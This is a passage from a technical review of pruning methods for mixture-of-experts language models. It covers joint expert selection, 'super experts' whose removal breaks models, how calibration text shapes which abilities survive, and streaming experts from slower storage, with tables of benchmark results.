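| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 32 | 97.6 | 84.1 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, programming | 48 | 66.7 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 32 | 97.9 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 86.9 |
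| GLM-4.5-Air, programming | 64 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 56.2 |

Choosing experts jointly scores 3 to 11 points higher than REAP in these rows. With half the experts kept, the advantage on mathematics almost disappears, and Qwen3-30B solved 95.5% of the problems with OptEP and 94.7% with REAP. Each of these models serves one subject, so the results at extreme pruning rates are weak evidence about pruning a model for general use.

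Weighting the tokens raised Qwen3-235B's programming score by 9 points in the harshest setting but lowered Qwen3-30B's mathematics score by 5.

OptEP needs more compute than a method that runs one forward pass. It optimises every layer on about half a million tokens, and the experiments used four high-end graphics cards for Qwen3-30B and eight for Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.5-Air. Like HOPE, it chooses the experts in each layer as if all other layers were intact, and it deletes the same number from each layer.

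Mixtral has few enough experts per layer that an exact search can find the set that best reconstructs the layer's output. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compared this search with OptEP's approximate shortcut on two versions of their objective, two tasks and two pruning rates. The shortcut gave higher accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 3 points. The set that best reconstructs each layer's output therefore does not always best preserve the model's answers, and a more thorough search for it may not help.

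Adjusting the surviving weights helped Mixtral much more than improving the selection of experts. With four of eight experts kept, Mixtral solved 12.0% of GSM8K problems using the experts chosen by Lu and colleagues' earlier exhaustive search, and 12.9% using those chosen by OptEP. Adjusting the weights raised this to 28.2%, still well short of the intact model's 47.6%.

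## A few experts whose removal breaks the model

Choosing experts jointly helps when the damage comes from the combined effect of many deletions. But in some models, removing a handful of particular experts does more damage than removing a well-chosen half of the others. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, call these super experts. Qwen3-30B has three among its 6,144 experts. When Su and colleagues switched off those three, the model answered nearly every mathematics problem by repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

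### How three experts affect every later layer

In Qwen3-30B, the process starts with the first token of a text.

1. In layers 1, 2 and 3, the router gives this token a very high score for one particular expert, number 68, 92 and 82 respectively. It spreads its scores for other tokens fairly evenly.
2. Each of these experts has one unusually large weight in its output matrix, which turns the token's input into one extreme number. All three write that number to the same entry of the token's vector, entry 940 of 2,048.
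3. The extreme numbers add up in the residual stream and stay there through nearly all later layers. Researchers call such a value a massive activation. It can be up to 100,000 times as large as other values in the stream.
4. Each later layer normalises the vector before using it. Suppose every entry is 1 except for one entry of 1,000. The root mean square is then about 22, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.045.
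5. The first token's key still matches the queries of other tokens closely, so it draws a large share of their attention. Its value vector is small, so this attention adds little to the stream. The token has become an attention sink.

The sink absorbs attention from heads that have nothing relevant to read. Su and colleagues measured step 5 in Llama-2-7B, a model without experts.

Switching off all three super experts in Qwen3-30B eliminated the massive activations, and the first token lost about 90% of the attention it had drawn. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) removed only the extreme value from expert 68's output at the first three positions, and the attention sink lost two thirds of its attention. A random change of the same size had much less effect.

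The order in which massive activations and the sink appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear one or two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia, and in the same layer as the sink in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they arise abruptly in a single layer in most language models. This is also true of Mixtral, but in Qwen3-30B they build up over three layers.

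### The identification rule

To find super experts, Su and colleagues run sample text through the model and record $a_{\ell,e}$, the largest absolute value that expert $e$ in layer $\ell$ ever outputs. An expert qualifies if

$$a_{\ell,e} > P_{99.5}, \qquad a_{\ell,e} > \tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max}, \qquad \ell \in L,$$

where $P_{99.5}$ is the 99.5th percentile over all experts, $a_{\max}$ is the overall maximum, and $L$ is the set of layers in which the massive activations form.

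In Qwen3-30B the first threshold is 7.3 and the second is 74.4. The three super experts have outputs of 744, 540 and 430, and the next expert's output is 63.5. The same three qualify on English, Chinese, mathematics and code, and in the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the model. Moving the percentile between 95 and 99.9, or the fraction between 0.07 and 0.1, did not change which experts qualified in Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Mixtral. The boundary is less clear in DeepSeek-R1, where the tenth-highest output is 67.0 and the cut-off is 61.6, and the robustness test did not include that model.

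The condition on layers excludes experts with extreme outputs near the end of the network. Removing three such experts from Qwen3-30B's last layer raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, while removing the three super experts raised it to 59.86.

### What their removal does

Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router picked them, and compared this with skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts. The first three rows of the table show averages over nine tests, mostly multiple choice. The last two rows show averages over five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming, where the models reason at length before answering.

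| Model | Experts removed | Accuracy, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 | 6.31 | 10.75 |
| Mixtral | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 | 3.84 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 69.33 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
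| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

Removing random experts has no measurable effect. Removing the super experts does the most harm on tasks that require written solutions, as removing layers does. Without its three super experts, Qwen3-30B fell from 89.61 to 42.38 on GSM8K but only from 79.50 to 76.05 on an easy multiple-choice science test.

The DeepSeek-R1 result is harder to interpret than the others because five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A random draw of ten from 15,677 experts almost never includes a shared expert, so the control removes far less computation. Pruning methods usually keep shared experts, so they risk removing only the other five. Qwen3-30B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so their results do not have this problem.

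Su and colleagues also propose that super experts help a model recognise where a text ends. They trained a tool on Llama-3.2-1B that splits a layer's activity into interpretable features, and the features tied to the model's decisive weights responded mainly to the end-of-text token. This is weak evidence because, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), massive activations occur mostly on first tokens and delimiters. An end-of-text token is a delimiter, so the features may only mark where massive activations occur.

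### Perplexity can mislead in both directions

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. DeepSeek-R1 solves almost nothing after its perplexity rises from 3.33 to 5.18, even though it still gives the actual next token, on a geometric average, 64% of the probability it gave before. Mixtral's perplexity rose by a slightly larger factor, but it kept 49.38 of its 67.84 points.

The mismatch arises because a perplexity test always gives the model the correct preceding text, whereas errors build up when the model continues from its own output. One of DeepSeek-R1's replies to a mathematics problem began with broken phrases and then repeated the word "the" endlessly.

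The opposite error occurs in dense models, where a few individual weights can be decisive. Yu and colleagues discovered these "super weights" in 2024. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on the easy science test fell from about 61% to 27%, close to guessing. In OLMo-7B perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. As with deleted layers, multiple-choice accuracy misses much of the damage.

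A weight's size does not show whether removing it will break the model. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, including Llama-3.2-1B, with no measurable effect. Su and colleagues traced extreme activations back to four weights in Llama-3.2-1B, and removing those four made the model produce gibberish. The same tracing in Qwen3-30B led to one weight in each super expert, and removing only those weights made the model repeat itself.

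### Which scores would have kept them

Usage counts are the riskiest score to prune by, because they can lead to deleting super experts. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B's router sends its super experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times the tokens they would get if all experts were used equally. They adapted the model to label abusive comments, using optimised instructions or learned prompt vectors, and then deleted the least-used experts from each version. Every version that lost all three super experts stopped giving readable answers.

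In one of these versions, the deleted half of the experts had handled only 5.5% of the routed traffic, yet the score after pruning was 0.330, the value for empty answers. When Aleksandrov and colleagues deleted the same number of experts but kept the super experts, the score rose to 0.768. The unpruned version scored 0.805.

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) compares six scores for choosing which half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts to delete. Only pruning by usage count removed expert 54 of layer 3, one of the two super experts. It gave an accuracy of 55.00, compared with 61.20 for MoNE's score. Restoring that expert closed 91% of the gap on one calibration sample and 83% on another. Losing a super expert might also explain why Kimi-K2 collapsed when Lasby and colleagues pruned it by frequency, but that is a guess.

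All the averaged scores kept expert 54, including REAP, which averages over the tokens that use an expert. But averaging doesn't guarantee that a score will keep such an expert, because the average depends on how many ordinary tokens also use it. Suppose the calibration set has 50 passages of 2,000 tokens each. Experts A and B both output a vector of length 500 on the first token of each passage and of length 1 on every other token they process. A processes 1,000 tokens and B processes 20,000. Expert C, an ordinary expert, processes 10,000 tokens, always with an output of length 4.

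| Score | A | B | C | Deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 1,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | A |
| Total output length | 25,950 | 44,950 | 40,000 | A |
| Average output length | 25.95 | 2.25 | 4 | B |
| Root mean square length | 111.8 | 25.0 | 4 | C |
| Maximum length | 500 | 500 | 4 | C |

Pruning by average score keeps A, which receives few ordinary tokens, and removes B, even though B's first tokens are equally decisive. The ranking also depends on passage length. If the same text were split into passages of 500 tokens, it would contain four times as many first tokens, B's average would rise to 5.99, and C would be removed first.

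Squaring before averaging gives rare large effects more weight. In *RAZOR*, Song and Zheng (2026) measure how much the layer's output changes when an expert is removed and replaced, and take the root mean square over the tokens that use the expert. With half the experts of GLM-4.7-Flash deleted, their method averaged 40.1 on nine tasks, compared with 34.5 for REAP and 44.8 for the intact model. The gain over REAP may come mostly from the quantity they measure rather than from squaring, because when Ali and colleagues squared plain output lengths, the results barely differed from those of ordinary averaging.

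Ranking experts by maximum output keeps super experts by construction, but it ranks the other experts poorly. It also flags the experts in the last layer, which can be removed without harm. In the small model OLMoE, a scale-adjusted version of the rule flagged one expert whose removal lowered the score by 0.17 points, which is within the margin of error. The rule also misses some important experts. Ali and colleagues identified a group of OLMoE experts that matter for MMLU but have outputs of ordinary size.

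Even direct ablation can miss an important expert if it measures the loss on text. Removing expert 54 alone from DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76, a change in average loss of 0.03, but lowered accuracy across nine tasks by 5.17 points. Removing both super experts lowered accuracy by 8.86 points, a larger drop than the 5.96 points from deleting 832 of the model's 1,664 routed experts by MoNE's score.

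### Protection in 2026 methods

Most methods published in 2026 do not explicitly protect super experts. Liu and colleagues, *FN-Prune*, *RAZOR* and *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) all delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, so a super expert survives only if its score is high enough. *MAESTRO* is a particular concern because it scores experts by routing patterns.

*Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a safeguard. It ranks the experts separately on Wikipedia text and on web pages, then protects the top experts from each list in turn. This keeps an expert that scores high on either kind of text, but would still prune a super expert whose average score is low on both.

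Explicitly exempting super experts from pruning would take little effort. Su and colleagues published a tool that finds them from sample text, and keeping three experts out of 6,144 hardly changes the size of the pruned model.

Some models do not need the exemption. Ali and colleagues found no super experts in OLMoE or in Moonlight, another model with 64 experts per layer. Aleksandrov and colleagues found two in gpt-oss-20b, but removing both raised the unadapted model's comment-labelling score from 0.631 to 0.660, and the largest drop in any adapted version was from 0.784 to 0.726. Every attention head in gpt-oss has a learned option to attend to no token, so the model relies less on an attention sink. The experiment covered only one task, and other tasks may need the two experts.

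Training can also weaken the link between extreme values and sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changes to normalisation eliminate massive activations but leave the sinks in place. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the developers of LongCat-Flash added training penalties that suppress both.

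## Abilities lost because the calibration text did not use them

Super experts are the same whatever text an engineer runs through the model, but the ranking of most other components depends on the text. Any score based on sample text can rate a component low just because the model didn't need it for that sample. The problem is clearest in mixture-of-experts models, where some experts work mainly on one kind of text.

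### One model pruned on two kinds of text

Lasby and colleagues pruned Qwen3-30B twice with each score, calibrating once on C4 web text and once on programming exercises with solutions. The table gives the average of two coding benchmarks and the average of eight multiple-choice tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Score and share of experts deleted | Coding, web text | Coding, code text | Multiple choice, web text | Multiple choice, code text |
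|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| Frequency, 25% | 0.000 | 0.553 | 0.709 | 0.600 |
| EAN, 25% | 0.000 | 0.554 | 0.713 | 0.603 |
| REAP, 25% | 0.508 | 0.551 | 0.702 | 0.665 |
| Frequency, 50% | 0.000 | 0.452 | 0.545 | 0.483 |
| EAN, 50% | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.667 | 0.493 |
| REAP, 50% | 0.217 | 0.541 | 0.580 | 0.503 |

After calibration on web text, pruning experts by frequency (how often each expert is used) or by EAN (the total length of an expert's output vectors) left a model that solved no programming problems, even when only a quarter of the experts were removed. Its multiple-choice score fell by only about one point, so an engineer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss of coding ability. The web dataset C4 is an especially bad guide to coding because its developers removed every page containing a curly bracket to keep out computer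 code.

The calibration text causes more of the loss than ranking experts by usage does. Liu and colleagues deleted the least-used quarter of experts from a later version of Qwen3-30B. EvalPlus accuracy fell to zero when they counted usage on web text, but was 0.862 when they counted it on code, close to the intact model's 0.871.

Other models depend on the calibration text to different degrees. When REAP deleted a quarter of the experts in ERNIE-4.5, which has 64 per layer, the model's coding score fell from 0.523 to 0.133 with web text for calibration and to 0.512 with code. Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, fell from 0.296 to 0.230 with web text and to 0.263 with code. The gap may be smaller because Mixtral's few large experts specialise less.

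Calibrating on code does the opposite damage. When Lasby and colleagues deleted a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts by frequency, its score on MMLU's exam questions fell from 0.779 to 0.735 with web text as the calibration text and to 0.600 with code. When they deleted half the experts with REAP, MMLU fell to 0.517 with web text and 0.496 with code. Most of this larger loss therefore comes from the amount of pruning, and choosing the better of these two texts would have recovered little of it.

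Results are harder to predict for mathematics text. Ali and colleagues replaced experts with constant vectors, as MoNE does, and compared calibration on GSM8K word problems with calibration on general text. Calibrating on the word problems lowered the MMLU score by about 6 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but raised it in OLMoE and Moonlight, by 17 points in Moonlight with half the experts replaced. It also lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of everyday common sense, by 2.5 to 8.2 points in all six combinations of model and pruning rate. An engineer cannot safely infer from the subject of the calibration text alone which abilities will survive.

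### Why usage counts depend most on the text

Liu and colleagues measured how much each score in their family depends on the calibration text. They ranked the experts of four models on about half a million tokens each of web text, code and mathematics, then compared how far the three rankings agreed on which experts to delete. Averaging the score over the tokens that use an expert, instead of summing it, increased agreement most. Leaving out the gate weight increased it further. Including the length of the expert's output also helped, but squaring that length made little difference.

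In an invented example, a code specialist processes 10,000 tokens of a code sample, with an average gate weight of 0.4 and output vectors of length 6. A web sample of the same size contains little code, so the specialist processes only 50 of its tokens, with a gate weight of 0.2 and output vectors of length 5. A generalist processes 4,000 tokens of either sample, with a gate weight of 0.3 and output vectors of length 4.

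| Score | Specialist, code text | Specialist, web text | Generalist, either text | Deleted after web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10,000 | 50 | 4,000 | Specialist |
| EAN | 60,000 | 250 | 16,000 | Specialist |
| REAP | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Specialist |
| Average output length | 6 | 5 | 4 | Generalist |

The count falls 200-fold because it mostly measures how much code the sample contains. The gate weight falls because the router is less sure of its choice on stray scraps. The average output length hardly changes, because the expert does much the same thing whenever the router picks it. Liu and colleagues call this score the mean activation norm (MAN):

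$$\mathrm{MAN}_j = \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{t:\, j \in S_t} \|E_{j,t}\|,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of calibration tokens that use expert $j$. MSAN, the mean squared activation norm, squares each length before averaging. Both still need the calibration text to contain some tokens that use the expert, and an average over a handful of tokens is noisy.

Ranking experts by their position in the model's file would give the same order on every text and still be useless, so the evidence for MAN has to come from the pruned models. Liu and colleagues calibrated on web text, deleted a quarter of the experts and ran 16 tests of coding, writing, mathematics and multiple choice, which they grouped into six test scores. The better of MAN and MSAN beat the best earlier score by 1.3 points on OLMoE, 2.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 2.9 on ERNIE-4.5 and 8.8 on Qwen3-30B, an average of 4.0. Picking the better of the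 two new scores for each model slightly overstates their advantage.

Most of the gain on Qwen3-30B came from coding, where MAN reached 0.868 on EvalPlus and REAP reached 0.599. The smaller models lost nearly all their coding ability whichever attribution score was used. OLMoE fell from 0.341 to 0.009 with MAN, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from 0.549 to 0.025 with MSAN.

With half of Qwen3-30B's experts deleted after calibration on web text, each score preserved different abilities.

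| Score | HumanEval (programming) | WildBench (creative writing) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.939 | 0.644 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| EAN | 0.000 | 0.530 | 0.036 | 0.634 |
| REAP | 0.006 | 0.333 | 0.690 | 0.617 |
| MAN | 0.000 | 0.281 | 0.792 | 0.528 |
| MSAN | 0.256 | 0.217 | 0.784 | 0.527 |

Pruning with MAN preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability but lost more than half of its creative writing ability, while pruning with EAN did almost the reverse. MAN therefore reduces the influence of the calibration text, but the pruned model still loses some abilities.

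When the calibration text matched the task, attribution scores that include both the usage count and the gate weight ranked best in three of Liu and colleagues' six settings, and MAN ranked best in a fourth. The choice of score matters more for some models than for others. After calibration on code, with a quarter of the experts deleted, Qwen3-30B's EvalPlus results stayed between 0.851 and 0.871 across all nine attribution scores they compared, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's ranged from 0.297 to 0.465.

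### Giving some tokens more weight

Most scores treat every token of the calibration text alike, although experts change some tokens' vectors far more than others. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), which introduced the EASY-EP method, gives each token the weight

$$s_t = 1 - \cos(h_t, \tilde h_t),$$

where $h_t$ and $\tilde h_t$ are the token's vectors before and after the experts act on it. This is Block Influence for a single token.

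Suppose two experts each process 90 filler tokens, each with a weight of 0.01, and 10 important tokens, each with a weight of 0.4. Expert A's outputs have length 3 on filler tokens and 1 on important ones, while Expert B's have lengths 2 and 8. The plain average output length is 2.8 for A and 2.6 for B, so B would be pruned first. Multiplying each length by its token's weight and summing gives 6.7 for A and 33.8 for B, so A would be pruned first instead.

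The weighting also has the same weakness as Block Influence, in that a later layer can turn a small change of direction into a large effect. In *Less Token, More Signal* (ICML 2026), Zong, Zhang and colleagues present Step, which also concentrates on the most informative tokens but takes the model's loss into account when judging experts. They report that Step halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B in under ten minutes with minimal loss of performance, cutting memory use by nearly 50% and raising throughput by a factor of 1.5.

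Weighting helps when important tokens are present but outnumbered. If the text contains no code at all, there are no code tokens to weight.

### Subject, language, and reading versus writing

How much the experts that matter for one kind of text also matter for another depends more on subject than on language. Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) measured this in *KEEP* on Qwen3.6-35B, which has 256 experts per layer. They took three prompts from each of eight groups, used a REAP-style score to find the most important half of the experts for one group, and calculated those experts' share of another group's total score.

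| Experts chosen on | Mathematics | Code | Creative writing | Knowledge, English | Knowledge, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 93% | 82% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Code | 88% | 92% | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| Creative writing | 54% | 59% | 98% | 79% | 71% |
| Knowledge, English | 54% | 57% | 76% | 95% | 86% |

The half of the experts chosen on English knowledge questions holds 86% for the same kind of question in Chinese, but only 54% for mathematics, hardly more than the roughly 50% a random half would hold on average. Mathematics and code share many experts. The figures for experts chosen and tested on the same kind of question are somewhat inflated, because Kleinegger and Alistarh used the same three prompts for both steps.

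Prompts on the same subject also differ in which experts score highest. Across three models, the top quarter of experts for a single prompt held 84% to 94% of that prompt's total score. When the same quarter was used for all 24 prompts, it held 64% to 82%.

Even for a single prompt, a mixture-of-experts model uses partly different experts to read the prompt (prefill) and to write its answer token by token (decoding). Only 57% to 59% of the top quarter of experts were the same in both stages, compared with 25% expected by chance.

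Kleinegger and Alistarh found that REAP worked worse when calibrated on the model's own answers than on the reference answers supplied in the datasets. Part of the damage from pruning happens while the model reads the prompt. They tested a technique called SlimWise, in which the intact model reads the prompt and a REAP-pruned model writes the answer. Average accuracy was 2 to 4 points higher than with the pruned model alone at a pruning rate of 50%, and 4 to 9 points higher at 75%.

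### Losses hidden in an average

A pruned model's average score can stay level while some abilities improve and others get worse. In Ali and colleagues' OLMoE experiment, with half the experts replaced, switching the calibration text to word problems lowered the average of nine multiple-choice tests by only 0.16 points. But it raised the MMLU score by 9.61 points and lowered the WinoGrande score by 6.95.

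Accuracy scores also don't measure how many tokens a model generates, so a pruned model that still answers correctly may take longer and cost more to run. Kleinegger and Alistarh counted the tokens that three models generated across five benchmarks. With half the experts deleted by REAP, the models generated 38% to 164% more tokens than the intact versions. With three quarters deleted, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash generated about 20 times as many, which the researchers attribute to overlong reasoning and repetitive loops.

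Pruning had been found to cause uneven losses in image classifiers years earlier. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned classifiers by weight size and found that overall accuracy barely changed, while errors grew disproportionately on a minority of classes. The pictures on which the pruned and intact networks disagreed were often unusual or badly labelled, or showed several objects. A 2020 follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that compression can amplify errors on groups that are rare in the training data. Pruning by weight size uses no calibration set, so a better set would not have prevented these losses. Rare cases are vulnerable because a network has little capacity to spare for them, and an average over all pictures gives them little weight.

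Safety behaviour is another ability that ordinary tests do not measure. Chat models learn in training to refuse some requests, but a calibration set of web pages, code and mathematics gives them few occasions to do so. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) audited compressed language models in *Beyond Perplexity* and found that compression could reduce toxic and biased output while making other kinds of bias worse. The effects differed between social groups, and pruning changed the models' behaviour faster than storing weights in fewer bits did.

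Refusals can also become more frequent. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found in *Pruning for Protection* that removing a modest share of weights made some chat models more resistant to attempts to bypass their safety training, and that the gain was larger in models with stronger safety training to begin with. It is therefore hard to predict whether pruning will make a model refuse more or less often. Lasby and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Kleinegger and Alistarh all tested knowledge, mathematics and code, and some also tested writing or tool use, but none measured refusals. An engineer who prunes a chat model has to check separately whether it still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

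### Mixed calibration sets

One remedy is to calibrate on a mixture of everything the model should keep doing. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) tested this by deleting 30% of the experts of Qwen3.6-35B with REAP and changing only the calibration text. Web text from C4 gave the best scores on GSM8K and a version of MMLU but the weakest on four of the other five tests, including HumanEval. Mathematics text gave the best HumanEval score, ahead of code text, which is consistent with the overlap between mathematics and code that Kleinegger and Alistarh measured.

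The paper recommends REAP's official calibration mixture as the safest general choice because it avoids the largest failures in any one field. That is hard to reconcile with the result on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, where the model scored 0.148 when pruned using the mixture and 0.516 when pruned using code alone. A mixture gives each subject a smaller share of the calibration tokens, and the pruned model can keep only a limited number of experts.

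Kleinegger and Alistarh saw the same limit with a broad mixture of 3,584 prompts covering general questions, mathematics, code, tool use and creative writing. After REAP removed half their experts, three recent models lost 20 to 30 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but their MATH-500 scores changed by less than half a point. The mixture included many mathematics and code prompts, and the two subjects also share experts.

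Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b with the reconstruction method that Lu and colleagues developed for Mixtral. The pruned model matched or slightly exceeded the intact model with three quarters of its experts, and matched it with half. Adding calibration samples beyond a small number did not reliably help.

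| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.365 | 0.563 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.408 | 0.585 |
| C4 | 0.389 | 0.617 |
| Private Chinese corpus covering 26 subjects | 0.405 | 0.611 |

Calibrating on the broad texts worked about as well as calibrating on the mathematics text, even on a mathematics test. For seven languages, calibrating on English alone also worked about as well as calibrating in the test language, until the pruning became heavy. This agrees with the finding that experts transfer better between languages than between subjects.

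However, every pruned version beat the intact model on both tests, so the tests probably did not measure lost capacity. The study also did not test programming, which the choice of calibration text damaged most in Qwen3-30B. Its results support using broad text for light pruning of this model but provide little evidence about heavy pruning of other models.

Some abilities survive pruning even when the calibration text does not use them. Lasby and colleagues deleted 30% of the experts of Kimi-Linear-48B using calibration samples of at most 16,384 tokens, then tested the pruned model on documents of up to 131,072 tokens. Its score rose from 0.368 to 0.372 on one long-document benchmark and fell from 0.557 to 0.523 on another.

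A pruned model can score well on the subject used for calibration and still have lost other abilities. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), a version of Qwen3-30B with half its experts removed scored 0.898 on GSM8K after calibration on mathematics, slightly above the intact model's 0.891. A version calibrated on code scored 0.896 on HumanEval, against 0.933 for the intact model. Such results are enough for a model that will only do one job. For wider use, the tests should include subjects missing from the calibration set and require written answers, since multiple-choice scores can stay level while coding scores drop to zero.

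### Experts kept on slower storage

An engineer can also keep rarely used experts by storing them in main memory or on disk and loading them onto the graphics card when the router picks them. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the model slower. On the desktop computer that Kleinegger and Alistarh used, the graphics card received data from main memory at 27.9 gigabytes per second and from disk at only 6.7. Generating an answer slows down the most, because the router chooses experts again for every new token and may pick one from slow storage each time.

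The KEEP method combines streaming with temporary pruning. It stores every expert and chooses a separate set for each request.

1. The full model reads the prompt. Every expert takes part, including those on disk, and each one has to load only once per layer and batch of tokens.
2. For each layer, KEEP records the share $r_j$ of the router's picks that went to each expert $j$.
3. It multiplies the list of shares $r$ by a matrix $T$ to predict which experts will matter for the answer.
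4. It places the top experts on the graphics card and in main memory, and the router chooses only among them while the model writes.

The matrix is needed because reading and writing use different experts. To learn it, Kleinegger and Alistarh had the full model answer the 3,584 calibration prompts and recorded each expert's share $s_j$ of the gate-weighted output during the answer. They then chose the $T$ that minimises

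$$\sum_p \big\|\sqrt{s_p} - r_p T\big\|^2 + \lambda \|T\|^2,$$

where $p$ runs over the prompts and $\lambda$ limits the size of the entries. The square root keeps a few very large shares from dominating the fit.

The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing scores 25%. REAP deleted the same experts for every question, while KEEP chose a new set for each one.

| Model | Intact | REAP, 50% removed | KEEP, 50% set aside | REAP, 75% removed | KEEP, 75% set aside |
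|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 29.5 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 82.2 | 52.0 | 81.0 | 23.6 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.6 | 66.7 | 88.7 | 31.3 | 86.9 |

With a quarter of the experts available, REAP's models scored close to chance, while KEEP's kept most of their accuracy. Choosing a different set of experts for each question can therefore recover much of the knowledge that a fixed set loses. But KEEP needs more storage than REAP because it still has to store the whole model.

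KEEP also depends on running the full model on the prompt. When Kleinegger and Alistarh ran only REAP's fixed set of experts on the prompt at the 75% rate, and KEEP chose the experts for the answer based on what was recorded in that run, the average accuracy of Qwen3.6-35B across five tests fell from 76.7 to 52.6.

On the desktop computer, which had a 32-gigabyte graphics card, KEEP generated text with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next two to three times as fast as the widely used program llama.cpp. The wait before the first token was slightly longer with more than half the experts set aside.

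KEEP loses some accuracy on long tasks. With half the experts left on disk, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost nothing on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software projects. With three quarters left on disk, its score fell from 79.8 to 71.2. The set of loaded experts stays fixed while the model writes, so an answer that drifts to a new subject may need experts that KEEP did not load. The matrix $T$ also comes from a calibration set, and all five main benchmarks test subjects that this set covers. On a subject outside it, KEEP could choose the wrong experts, but the right ones would still be on disk for the next request or for running the full model.
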